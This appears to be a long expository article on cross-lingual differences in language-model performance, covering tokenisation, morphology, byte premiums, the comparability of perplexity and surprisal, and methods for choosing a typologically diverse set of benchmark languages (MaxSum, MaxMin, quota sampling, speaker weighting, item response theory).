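Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) reported those error rates in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*. They trained a single model on translated sentence pairs in 93 languages. The two languages differed in much more than grammar.

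| | Amharic | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored values | 9 | 0 |
| Training sentences | 88,000 | 8.2 million |
| Test sentences | 168 | 1,000 |
| Error rate, from English | 60.71% | 8.30% |
| Error rate, into English | 55.36% | 7.80% |

Arabic had 93 times as much training data as Amharic. The published comparison also mixes search directions. In the direction where Amharic's error rate is 60.71%, Arabic's is 8.30%. Artetxe and Schwenk warn that error rates are not directly comparable across languages, because each language has different test sentences. Amharic probably had the easier test, because the model had to find the right translation among 168 candidates, compared with 1,000 for Arabic.

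The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the results either. The next table pairs languages from the same experiment that had similar amounts of training data.

| Language | Training sentences | Error rate, from English |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 31,000 | 9.0% |
| Breton | 29,000 | 83.5% |
| Afrikaans | 67,000 | 11.2% |
| Amharic | 88,000 | 60.7% |
| Hindi | 288,000 | 5.8% |
| Georgian | 296,000 | 60.3% |

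In each pair, the second language has an error rate more than five times as high as the first. The most likely reason is that the first language benefits more from training data in other languages. Marathi shares a script and much of its vocabulary with Hindi, and Afrikaans developed from Dutch, which had 8.4 million sentences. Breton's only close relatives in the data, Irish and Cornish, had about 3,000 sentences between them. Amharic and Georgian each have a script that no other language in the data uses.

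A model can score low on a language because its training data contained too little text in that language or in similar ones, or because of the language's grammar. Comparing two languages is not enough to tell which of these caused the low score.

### Money, speakers and grammar

The approximate GDP of a language's users predicts the number of NLP papers on that language better than the number of users does, although the two predictors are strongly correlated. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compared them after searching more than 60,000 NLP papers for the names of languages. Nahuatl speakers, for example, are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so the paper assigned Nahuatl 1.3% of Mexico's GDP.

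The number of speakers is also a weak predictor of how many models a language has. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), speaker count explains 30% of the variation in model count when both are on a logarithmic scale. On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models.

Neither comparison includes model performance, although Blasi and colleagues also collected published scores for six NLP tasks. The comparisons therefore help explain why some languages lack data, but not how much that lack lowers scores. They do show how scores can correlate with grammar even if grammar has no effect on them, because wealth and some types of grammar are both concentrated in a few regions.

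### Are some languages harder to model?

Several teams have tried to remove the effect of data by training a separate model for each language on comparable text. They then measure surprisal, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text. If a model gives a sentence probability *P*, the sentence's surprisal is −log₂ *P*, so lower is better.

*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell et al., 2018) compared language models across 21 languages using the proceedings of the European Parliament, which have the same content in each language. The models did worse on some languages than others, which the paper attributed mainly to inflectional morphology, the endings that mark things like case and tense. It did not try to settle whether the differences came from the models or from some languages expressing more information. Eighteen of the 21 languages are Indo-European, and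 the other three, Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, are Uralic. With so few families, the effect of rich morphology is hard to distinguish from the effect of anything else that Uralic languages share.

Daniela Gerz and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 50 languages the same year. They contrasted agglutinative languages, which tend to use a separate piece of a word for each grammatical meaning, with fusional languages, which pack several meanings into one piece. In Turkish, an agglutinative language, *araba-lar-ı* means "the cars" as the object of a verb, where *-lar* marks the plural and *-ı* the object. In Spanish, a fusional language, the *-ó* of *habló*, "she spoke", marks the past, the third person and the singular. Models did worse on agglutinative languages, but the amount of training text differed between languages.

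Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, repeated the earlier work on a larger scale, adding Bible translations to the parliamentary text for a total of 69 languages. Some translations were missing, so they estimated each language's difficulty with a model of surprisal:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢ · exp(*d*ⱼ) · exp(*ε*ᵢⱼ)

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the surprisal of sentence *i* in language *j*, *n*ᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, which is the same in every language, *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the language, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is noise. A missing translation of a hard sentence therefore doesn't make a language look easier.

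The earlier finding about morphology did not hold up on this larger set, and Mielke and colleagues found no convincing correlation between difficulty and the features in WALS. The number of distinct words in the text did predict difficulty, as did its length in characters to a lesser extent. But a language with many endings has many distinct word forms, so the number of distinct words is partly a measure of morphology. These results are therefore weaker evidence against an effect of grammar than they seem.

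### Does the gap disappear with matched data?

These were all recurrent networks, an older design than transformers. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, checked whether the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages persists in newer models. They reanalysed Gerz and colleagues' results, controlling for the amount of training text, and the gap remained. It also remained in the benchmark scores of five families of multilingual models after they controlled for training data, language family and task.

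Their third analysis controlled best for the amount of training data. It used 1,989 small transformers, each trained on a fixed amount of text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in one of 252 languages. Performance was measured by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity, even after a control for language family.

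Arnett and Bergen then tested three possible causes. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) reanalysed all three tests in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* and argue that none of them can isolate a cause.

#### Tokenisers that split words badly

If a tokeniser splits *books* into *boo* and *ks* instead of *book* and *s*, it may be harder for a model to learn that the word is plural. This could affect agglutinative languages more because their words have more morphemes.

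Arnett and Bergen measured how often tokenisers split words at the correct boundary in 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages. Contrary to the prediction, the rate was higher for agglutinative languages (66%) than for fusional ones (53%). This rate did not correlate significantly with perplexity.

Their measure checks only one boundary per word, usually the one between the stem and an ending. Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in words with at least three pieces, in 13 languages. In 10 of the 13, tokenisers missed boundaries between two endings more often than the boundary after the stem. Tokenisers found 37% of the stem boundaries and 20% of the others in Finnish, and 89% and 18% in German. Neither type of language did consistently better, so bad splits may contribute to the gap, but there is no good evidence that they do.

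Arnett and Bergen also found that agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity.

Poelman and colleagues suggest measuring instead how many different tokens can precede or follow a given token inside a word. More options should make prediction harder. On their index, English scores 2.1, German 4.0, Lithuanian and Estonian both 6.3, and Finnish 7.1. Lithuanian is fusional and Estonian is agglutinative, so dividing languages into those two types hides how similar they are on this measure. The team has not yet shown that the index predicts model performance.

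#### Bytes per character

In UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character takes three. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs to express some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. It can be as high as 5. Two languages with the same number of bytes of training text may therefore have very different amounts of content.

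Arnett and Bergen turned to a second set of models, Goldfish, whose developers had scaled the training text by byte premium. If English got 10 megabytes, a language with a premium of 3 got 30. The average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that disparities in data explain the gap and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

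That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A difference of 8% remains, and a *p* of 0.077 means that a gap at least this large would appear in only about one in 13 experiments if there were no real difference. The paper's printed test statistic, *t* = 1.180, would give a *p* of about 0.24. It is probably a misprint for 1.780, which would give 0.077.

Poelman and colleagues add that more than the training data changed. The Goldfish tokenisers had 50,000 pieces instead of 32,000 and were trained on more text, and the set of languages was different. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A clean test would train two models per language that differ only in whether the amount of text is scaled.

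Controlling for byte premium may also remove part of the effect of grammar. Languages with long words need more bytes for the same content, so some of their premium comes from morphology. The practical advice for training a model is to use more text in such languages, whether or not grammar is the cause, but the control can make it harder to tell whether grammar matters.

#### Weaker transfer between unlike languages

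A model can apply what it learns from one language to another. Artetxe and Schwenk also tested 29 languages for which their model had no training data. The error rate from English was 12.6% for Asturian, which is close to Spanish, and 13.4% for Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but 89.7% for Welsh and 90.9% for Xhosa.

Yiddish is closely related to German, which had 8.7 million training sentences, but it is written in the Hebrew alphabet, and its error rate was 93.3%. A different script can apparently block transfer even between closely related languages, at least in a model from 2018.

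None of this isolates the effect of grammar, because Asturian shares its vocabulary and alphabet with Spanish as well as its grammar. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pires and colleagues as evidence that transfer works better between typologically similar languages. But such languages are often related and share words too, so any test of this has to separate shared grammar from shared vocabulary.

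### Why scores and losses are hard to compare

All the studies of which languages are harder to model assume that scores are comparable across languages, but perplexity scores are not. Suppose two models each need 60 bits to encode translations of the same sentence.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Tokens | 10 | 20 |
| Characters | 50 | 25 |
| Perplexity | 2⁶ = 64 | 2³ = 8 |
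| Bits per character | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Language B looks eight times easier by perplexity and twice as hard by bits per character, although both models did equally well on the sentence.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) trained 50 small models on parallel text in ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes per language. The rank correlation between perplexity and the number of tokens was −0.93, so texts split into more tokens tended to have lower perplexity. Bits per byte correlated just as strongly with the number of bytes (−0.94). Total surprisal per sentence had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters, but its correlation with characters was −0.38, and ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

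The team then tested larger multilingual models, including BLOOM, whose developers published the make-up of its training data. Russian, of which BLOOM saw very little, had the best perplexity of four languages because the tokeniser split it into many small pieces. Chinese, the second-largest language in BLOOM's training data, had the worst bits per character. Only total surprisal ranked the languages by how much text BLOOM had seen. The perplexity result also weakens Arnett and Bergen's results, since most of their tests rely on perplexity.

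#### Which translation to use

Parallel text only partly solves the problem, because a sentence has many correct translations. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compares about 2,000 English sentences with four German versions of each: two translations and a heavy paraphrase of each translation. For 47% of the sentences, the average surprisal per token in English fell between the values for the German versions, so which language looked harder depended on the German version chosen.

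Over the whole set, German looked easier than English with any of the four original versions. The order reversed only when the researchers picked the version with the highest surprisal for every sentence. No translator would do that consistently, so this reversal shows the worst-case effect of wording. In *Apples to Apples?*, which used two translations per sentence and no paraphrases, rankings by total surprisal became stable at around 500 sentences.

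The two papers still disagree about which language is harder. German has the lower average surprisal per token in one, while English has the lower total surprisal per sentence in the other. Splitting German into more tokens would lower its average without lowering its total, which may explain the disagreement, but the papers also use different models.

A language can have higher total surprisal because the model is worse at it or because its grammar requires speakers to express more information. Turkish evidential endings, for example, carry information that an English sentence can leave out, and even a perfect model would need extra bits for it.

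#### Scores on tasks

Task scores avoid some of these problems, but they aren't always comparable across languages. XNLI scores are reasonably comparable because the items are professional translations of the same questions. Scores on exams written separately for Indonesia and Korea can't be compared this way, because nobody has matched the exams' difficulty.

MultiBLiMP draws its items from different texts in each language, and the number of items ranges from 7 for Gujarati to 4,615 for Old Russian. A single mistake in Gujarati therefore lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. The task also varies, because a language with ten noun classes has more ways to get agreement wrong than one that distinguishes only singular and plural.

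### A checklist for a sound test

None of the studies above meets all the conditions needed to claim that a feature lowers scores. *Apples to Apples?* has the best-matched training data, but its ten languages are too few to test most features.

1. Use the same test content in every language, with at least 500 professionally translated sentences and, if possible, two independent translations of each. Features that translation tends to remove, such as evidentials, need native items of matched difficulty instead.
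2. Match the training data by content. Parallel text is best, though few works besides the Bible exist in enough languages. The number of sentences is a better substitute than the number of tokens, words or characters, all of which depend on grammar or the tokeniser. If a developer hasn't disclosed the training data, compare languages with similar amounts of web text, and treat the match as rough.
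3. Control for script and tokeniser. Use the same tokeniser algorithm for every language, train it on the same text as the model, and repeat the test with several vocabulary sizes. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so any difference between its two scores comes from the script.
4. Include several languages for each feature value, from different families, and keep the same languages throughout the tests. Prefer a graded measure, such as the number of cases, to broad groups like "agglutinative".
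5. Allow for related languages. Ten Bantu languages are not ten independent observations, so the statistical model should include family and region. Relatives that differ on the feature are especially valuable. Kannada has lost the distinction between inclusive and exclusive "we" that its relative Tamil keeps, so comparing them holds much of the rest of the grammar constant.
6. Choose a measure that means the same thing in every language, such as total surprisal on parallel text or accuracy on translated questions. Report the size of the difference with a margin of error, since a result that narrowly misses statistical significance is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

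## Selecting languages for a benchmark

A sound test needs several languages from different families for each feature value, but most teams can cover only 10 or 20 languages in total. Which languages they should choose depends on what they want to claim, so the procedure starts with that claim.

1. Write down what the result should generalise to.
2. List the languages that could go into the benchmark (the sampling frame).
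3. Decide between a variety sample, which is better at finding failures, and a probability sample, which is better for estimating an average.
4. Select the languages with a method that another team could repeat.
5. Score each language separately.
6. Report how the sample came about along with the scores.

Many teams start at step 4 and look for a claim afterwards.

### The claim and the frame

A team building a question-answering test in 20 languages could make any of four claims, and each requires different languages and a different summary.

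| Claim about the system | Languages to choose | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| It works whatever a language's grammar is like | Variety sample | The lowest scores, with the languages they belong to |
| This is how well it works in a typical language | Probability sample | Average over languages, with a margin of error |
| This is how well it works for a typical person | Sample weighted by speakers | Average weighted by speakers |
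| It works in these 20 languages | Those 20 | The score for each language |

The last claim requires no sampling, and it is the only one that a convenience sample can support.

If the team relies on existing data, its sampling frame contains only languages that have both a dataset and a grammatical description. Gaps in Grambank alone exclude four of the 11 languages in XCOPA and four of the 11 in TyDi QA. If the team collects new data, the frame depends on where it can find and pay speakers. In either case, the team should record which languages it dropped and why, because its claim cannot cover them.

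The team also has to decide whether the frame includes languages missing from the models' training data. Most of the 1,500 languages in the topic classification experiment were in no model's training data, which is partly why the average over all of them was so low. That average is a fair measure of how well the models work across the world's languages, but a poor measure of how well they work in the languages they support.

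### One language per family or genus

NLP teams that have a method for choosing languages most often take one from each of several families. This is easy to do and to explain, and it rules out the worst samples, such as ten Germanic languages.

The main evidence against relying on language family to choose languages is that 32% of the languages in Grambank have their closest grammatical match in another family. This figure slightly overstates the problem because isolates, about 4% of those languages, can only match a language from another family. Without them, the share is still about 30%.

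The choice within each family also matters. The Indo-European place could go to French, which has all nine of the European features that Haspelmath counted, or to Hindi, the most ordinary language in Schnoebelen's ranking, so two teams that both follow the rule can end up with very different samples. A team that wants 20 languages also has to choose 20 of more than 200 families.

Families are also uneven units, and some are disputed. Ploeger and colleagues quote the linguist R. M. W. Dixon, who doubted in 1997 that anyone had proved Niger-Congo to be a family. Creoles, such as Haitian Creole, are hard to place in any family tree, so some typologists leave them out.

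Sampling by genus partly avoids disputes over classification because linguists agree more about genera than about families. It is a reasonable choice when a team has no typological data for many of its languages. The team should then pick languages at random within each genus, since choosing the one with the most data would again produce a convenience sample.

### Quotas for regions

Typologists have more careful versions of this method. Miestamo and colleagues compare two that linguists designed for variety samples.

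The Genus-Macroarea method divides the world into six regions and gives each a quota proportional to its number of genera. The table shows the quotas for a sample of 50 languages, using genus counts from an earlier edition of WALS.

| Region | Genera | Languages in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 70 | 7 |
| Eurasia | 39 | 4 |
| Southeast Asia and Oceania | 45 | 5 |
| Australia and New Guinea | 134 | 14 |
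| North America | 92 | 10 |
| South America | 95 | 10 |

Within a region, the team draws a genus at random and then a language from that genus. It does not sample a family again until it has sampled every family in the region, and it never takes two languages from one genus unless the sample is larger than the number of genera.

The Diversity Value method allocates languages by the shape of each family tree, regardless of geography or the number of languages in the family. A family whose tree has many branches gets more languages in the sample, and old splits count for more than recent ones. The weakness is that a tree's shape also depends on how closely linguists have studied the family. In one catalogue, the group called German has as many levels below it as the whole Uralic family, although Uralic is thousands of years older.

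Miestamo and colleagues simulated the Diversity Value and Genus-Macroarea methods by drawing samples of 50 to 900 languages with each and counting how many values of 141 WALS features the samples contained. At every size, samples from both methods contained significantly more values than random samples. Diversity Value tended to capture more values in smaller samples and Genus-Macroarea in larger ones, and the choice of family tree mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The simulation did not go below 50 languages, so it is only indirect evidence about a benchmark of 20.

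A quota by genera can also overrepresent a region. New Guinea has a great many genera, but its languages have been in contact for so long that they may be less varied than one would expect from that number. In 2008, Dahl instead built a sample of 101 languages by dropping one language from each pair that was too similar in WALS. The sample included 39 languages from the Americas and 8 from Europe.

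Existing benchmarks cannot fill such quotas. The table's quota for languages of the Americas is 20, but Uppadhyay and colleagues found 14 across the 51 benchmarks they audited. The quota for Australia and New Guinea is 14, and they found two in all of Oceania.

Typologists can correct for milder shortages. In an earlier study, Miestamo had usable sources for 97% of the genera in Eurasia but only 43% of those in Australia and New Guinea, so he cut every region to 43%. This reduced the sample from 239 languages to 178 but balanced it. An NLP benchmark with only two languages from Australia and New Guinea covers at most 1.5% of that region's genera. The same rule would leave it with only about seven languages, or 1.5% of the world's 475 genera. A team in this position should instead fill the quotas it can and publish the shortfall for each region.

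### Choosing by grammatical distance

Typologists use families and regions because they usually cannot select languages by their grammar. For example, choosing languages because they are verb-final and have postpositions would make it circular to conclude that the two features tend to occur together. Benchmark builders can select languages by grammar without this problem because they are measuring how well a system performs.

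Ploeger and colleagues therefore select directly from the distances between languages in Grambank. Their two algorithms, MaxSum and MaxMin, differ only in step 3.

1. For each language in the frame, add up its distances to all the others. Take the language with the largest total.
2. Add the language furthest from that one.
3. For each remaining language, look at its distances to the languages already chosen. MaxSum adds these distances and takes the language with the largest sum. MaxMin notes only the smallest distance and takes the language for which it is largest.
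4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is big enough.

Suppose the frame has four languages and the team wants three.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.92 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.20 | – | 0.45 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | – |
| Total | 2.32 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

P has the largest total, and Q is the furthest from P, so both algorithms start with P and Q. The candidates for the third place are R and S.

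| Candidate | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

MaxSum selects R, which scores 1.10 to S's 1.00. MaxMin selects S, which scores 0.50 to R's 0.20. R is grammatically close to Q, so the MaxSum sample contains two similar languages at one extreme. S is in the middle, so the MaxMin sample covers the space more evenly.

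Both algorithms are shortcuts. With four languages, it is easy to check every possible set of three, and both algorithms found the best one for their goal here. With 1,500 languages, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sets of 20. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Ploeger and colleagues tried checking every set, but the program never finished. They cite a review that found simple shortcuts like these give good solutions.

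Ploeger and colleagues present MaxSum as the method for variety samples and MaxMin as the method for probability samples, but MaxMin fits that purpose only loosely. A probability sample needs languages that are independent in descent and contact, and MaxMin selects only on grammar. It also starts from the same two outliers as MaxSum, so unusual languages are still likely to make up a larger share of the sample than of the world's languages.

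Both algorithms select extremes, which also makes them more likely to pick languages with coding errors. If a coder has entered several wrong values for a language in Grambank, the language will look unusual. Someone should check the selected languages' recorded values before paying for data collection. It also helps to run the algorithm from several starting languages and see which languages it selects every time.

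The distances can measure something other than grammar. Ploeger and colleagues also ran MaxMin on languages' geographical coordinates to choose 20 that are far apart. A team working on speech could use the sound features in URIEL+.

### How samples of 20 compare

Ploeger and colleagues used each method to draw samples of 20 languages from Grambank, repeating the methods that involve chance ten times. The fourth column below is the average grammatical distance between two languages in the sample, and the last column is the average share of features on which they have the same value.

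| Method | Feature value inclusion | Entropy | Distance | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly used languages | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| By family | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| By genus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxSum | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| MaxMin | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Sampling by family or genus is hardly better than picking languages from Grambank at random. The two algorithms score far higher than every other method, but this is partly because of how they are designed. They maximise distance, so a high average distance only confirms that they work. Entropy is not independent evidence either, because a more even split on a feature raises both entropy and average distance. If 4 of 20 languages have a feature, 4 × 16 = 64 pairs differ on it, and if 10 have it, 100 pairs do.

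Inclusion is the fairest metric for comparing the two algorithms because neither optimizes it directly. A sample with an inclusion of 0.94 lacks about 25 values, and one with 0.99 lacks about four.

The commonly used languages score lowest on diversity, but they are close to a random sample on every measure. Yet in the topic classification and translation experiments, average model performance was far higher on these languages than on random samples. This overstatement is probably more because they have much more training data than because they are slightly less diverse. A team that wants a realistic average should therefore consider the resource classes of its languages as well as their grammar.

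Ploeger and colleagues did not include the typologists' quota methods in this comparison, so we don't know how well a quota sample of 20 languages would do.

### How many languages

With MaxSum and MaxMin, feature value inclusion hardly rises after about 20 languages. Among the papers in the 2024 survey, most of which did not select languages by grammar, it levelled off at around 40. The algorithms need fewer languages because each new one has to differ from those already in the set, so it tends to add missing values. A language added because data exist often resembles one already in the set.

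In both cases, the curve flattens because the remaining values are rare, so a randomly chosen set of languages must be very large to include them. Listing the missing values and looking for languages that have them is more efficient.

Twenty languages are therefore enough for a variety sample that should contain most individual feature values at least once. Testing whether a feature affects scores takes more, because it requires several unrelated languages for each value being compared. Estimating an average precisely also takes more, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of languages.

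A team with a fixed budget can often improve the estimate by using fewer questions in more languages. Suppose the standard deviation of scores across languages is 20 points, about what Chen and Jumelet found among languages with little web text, and a typical model gets 70% of the questions right. The table compares two ways of spending 5,000 questions.

| Languages | Questions per language | Error from too few questions, per language | Standard error of the average over languages |
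|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 125 | 4.1 points | 3.2 points |

Spreading a fixed annotation budget over more languages makes the average score more precise but each language's own score less precise. This assumes a random sample and ignores the fixed cost of starting work in a new language, which can be high when the team has to find and train annotators.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) suggests that halving a test does little harm to the ranking of models. They ran 102 open models on a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in 11 languages. For each language, they used difficulty alone to pick the half of the questions that should be the most informative. The ranking of models on that half had a median correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on the full test, even for models left out when selecting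 the questions. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full test includes the selected questions.

### Extending an existing benchmark

Most teams extend existing benchmarks more often than they create new ones. MaxSum can also suggest the next language to add by treating the current ones as already chosen. Ploeger and colleagues did this for five datasets, including the Aya Evaluation Suite, which tests open-ended text generation.

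| Dataset | Languages (in Grambank) | Suggested addition | Entropy before and after | Inclusion before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 195 (105) | Tariana | 0.717 → 0.721 | 0.988 → 0.988 |
| Universal Dependencies | 158 (80) | Tariana | 0.681 → 0.687 | 0.985 → 0.985 |
| TyDi QA | 11 (7) | Movima | 0.627 → 0.693 | 0.883 → 0.928 |
| XCOPA | 11 (7) | Tariana | 0.599 → 0.667 | 0.873 → 0.913 |
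| Aya Evaluation Suite | 7 (5) | Yele | 0.571 → 0.660 | 0.841 → 0.898 |

Adding one well-chosen language noticeably raises the entropy of a small dataset. Entropy tends to rise with any addition, but Movima adds 0.066 to TyDi QA, whereas adding a random eighth language to seven random ones would add only 0.01 or 0.02 for a typical feature. For the two large datasets the gain is negligible.

Tariana, an Arawakan language of the Vaupés region in northwestern Brazil, is polysynthetic, a type that benchmarks rarely include. Its speakers marry people who speak other languages but strongly avoid mixing languages, at least in vocabulary. The language has also developed features that its close relatives lack. Ploeger and colleagues do not argue that every dataset should include Tariana, and they note that it is spoken in a remote area.

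They then tried a more realistic set of candidates for Universal Dependencies: languages for which people have offered to annotate data but have not yet delivered any. Seventeen of these were new to the project and described in Grambank, and MaxSum chose Seri, an isolate spoken in Mexico. Adding Seri raises entropy from 0.681 to 0.685, compared with 0.687 for Tariana. Restricting the choice to languages with a willing contributor made very little difference here, but it may make more for a small dataset, where the best addition matters more.

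### Objections to selecting by grammar

Selecting languages by grammar alone can use up a team's budget on languages that hardly anyone speaks. This is a problem if the aim is to serve as many people as possible. It matters less if the aim is to find where a system fails, because a failure on Tariana's long words may predict failures in more widely spoken languages with long words. One compromise is to limit the candidates, for example to languages with at least a million speakers, and then run MaxMin on those. The resulting sample will still be more varied than a list of the largest languages, but it will lack any feature value that occurs only in the excluded languages.

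An algorithm may also pick languages that have no data. Narrowing the frame solves this too, as the Seri case shows, but it brings back some of the skew. The 17 languages on that list are there because a volunteer came forward, which is how Universal Dependencies became skewed. A team that narrows its frame should run the algorithm on the full frame as well and publish both lists. Comparing the two shows where new data would help most.

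A community may not want the technology, or may not want outsiders to collect its language for it. Ploeger and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Steven Bird, say that this work should be a collaboration that involves speakers. Selecting languages by algorithm helps when a community declines, because the team can remove its language from the frame and run the algorithm again, and the next choice will usually be nearly as good. But a community can only decline if someone asks, and a benchmark made from published Bible translations or grammar books can include a language without its speakers hearing about it.

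These samples give rare grammatical types more weight than they have in the world, which helps to find failures but distorts the average. A team that needs both kinds of result could compute the average on 20 languages drawn at random by genus, and use another five or ten from MaxSum only to look for failures.

### Weighting by speakers

Selecting by grammar treats languages as the units that count, but a company or a ministry may care more about people. The speaker-weighted average is

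average = Σ *s*ₗ · *x*ₗ / Σ *s*ₗ

where *x*ₗ is the score on language *l* and *s*ₗ is its number of speakers. The difference can be enormous. The table uses the language and speaker counts of Joshi and colleagues, with invented scores for a system that does worse where there are less data.

| Resource class | Languages | Speakers | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | 90 |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | 80 |
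| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | 70 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.3 billion | 50 |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | 40 |
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 20 |

The system fails in most languages but works reasonably well for most speakers, so its average is 23 over languages and 67 over speakers.

To estimate the average score weighted by speakers, a team can draw languages with probability proportional to their number of speakers and take the plain average of the scores. It could also test the largest languages until they cover, say, 80% of speakers, but that estimate would probably be too high, because the remaining 20% mostly speak languages with less data.

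Speaker weighting also has problems. The weights depend on whether second-language speakers are counted, and counting them greatly increases the weight of English. Seven languages carry a third of the weight in the table, so a developer can raise the average by improving on languages that systems already handle well. Most datasets lack languages with very long words, and nearly all of those languages have few speakers, so a speaker-weighted sample is a poor test of grammar.

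Weighting languages by number of speakers is better for deciding whether to release a product, and selecting them by grammar is better for testing a claim that a method works for any language. Readers can calculate either average if the benchmark's scores are published for each language.

### Predicting scores for untested languages

No benchmark will cover 7,000 languages, so researchers may want to predict a model's scores on the untested ones. The simplest way is to use its score on a similar language that was tested. This can be badly wrong even for close relatives such as German and Yiddish, so a prediction has to account for script, training data and any related languages in that data, as well as grammar.

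Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, offers a more refined approach. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and in its simplest form the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Once there are enough answers to estimate θ and *b*, the formula can predict answers that nobody has collected.

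Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, adapted item response theory to translated tests. Their version allows a question to be harder in one language than in another, and a model to be better or worse in a language than its general ability suggests. They fitted it to 25 language models' answers to a multiple-choice test in 29 languages and used it to predict held-back answers. The predictions had a cross-entropy 11% to 16% lower than those of the best method based on accuracy alone. Cross-entropy measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

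This improvement is useful for filling gaps, because a team could run each model on some of the questions in each language and estimate the rest. The method also flagged possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English, while methods based on accuracy found them mostly in a few.

The method cannot make language-specific predictions for a language that nobody has tested, because the adjustments for a language have to come from answers in that language. Without those answers, the formula can use only the model's general ability and the question's general difficulty, so it would predict that the new language is like the average of the 29 tested languages.

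Dhar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that difficulty carries over well between languages. They estimated each mathematics question's difficulty separately in each of the 11 languages and compared the rankings.

| Pair of languages | Rank correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|
| German and Russian | 0.72 |
| English and Spanish | 0.67 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.50 |
| French and Swahili | 0.29 |
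| French and Telugu | 0.19 |

Knowing which questions are hard in French barely helps predict which are hard in Telugu. A question's difficulty rank among 250 varied across languages with an average standard deviation of 48.5 places, compared with about 72 if the rankings were unrelated. Dhar and colleagues trace this instability to particular questions that become harder or easier in translation, so checking those questions might improve predictions. They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models might be more consistent across languages.

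The correlations are weakest for the languages least like the European ones, where a team would most want a prediction. Before publishing predicted scores, the team should therefore test its method on languages it has already scored, hiding one whole family at a time along with its neighbours, much as the 2020 competition on predicting WALS values did with genera. Hiding whole families matters because predicting Danish from Norwegian is much easier than predicting a language like Seri, which has no close relatives. Predictions with errors of around 20 points can't replace testing, but they may still help a team decide which language to test next.

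### What a benchmark paper should report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the selection and to recalculate the averages.

- **The claim.** One sentence on which languages the results should generalise to, and whether the sample is a variety, probability, speaker-weighted or convenience sample. "Convenience sample" is an acceptable answer.
- **The frame.** The number of languages with usable data, the number with a grammatical description, and the languages left out, with reasons.
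- **The selection method.** The database and its version, the features, the distance measure, the rule for missing values, and the software with its starting language or random seed.
- **The languages.** A full list with a standard code for each, plus family, genus, script, resource class and number of speakers. Names alone are ambiguous. When two annotators listed the languages in the papers of the 2024 survey, they agreed only moderately, partly because a name like "Norwegian" can stand for more than one written language.
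- **Coverage.** Ploeger and colleagues recommend a measure such as feature value inclusion or mean pairwise distance. The missing feature values, by name, are more useful than either figure, and a random sample of the same size from the same frame gives a baseline.
- **The items.** How many there are in each language, and whether native speakers wrote them or someone translated them.
- **The scores.** One for each language, with a margin of error, next to any average. The paper should also state how the average weights the languages, and mark predicted scores as predicted.
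- **The setup.** According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Cohere and Google recommend publishing the exact wording of prompts, the evaluation code, the models' outputs and the versions used.

Most of this fits in one appendix table. The scores for each language and the list of what is missing take the most work, and a later team needs both to extend the benchmark.
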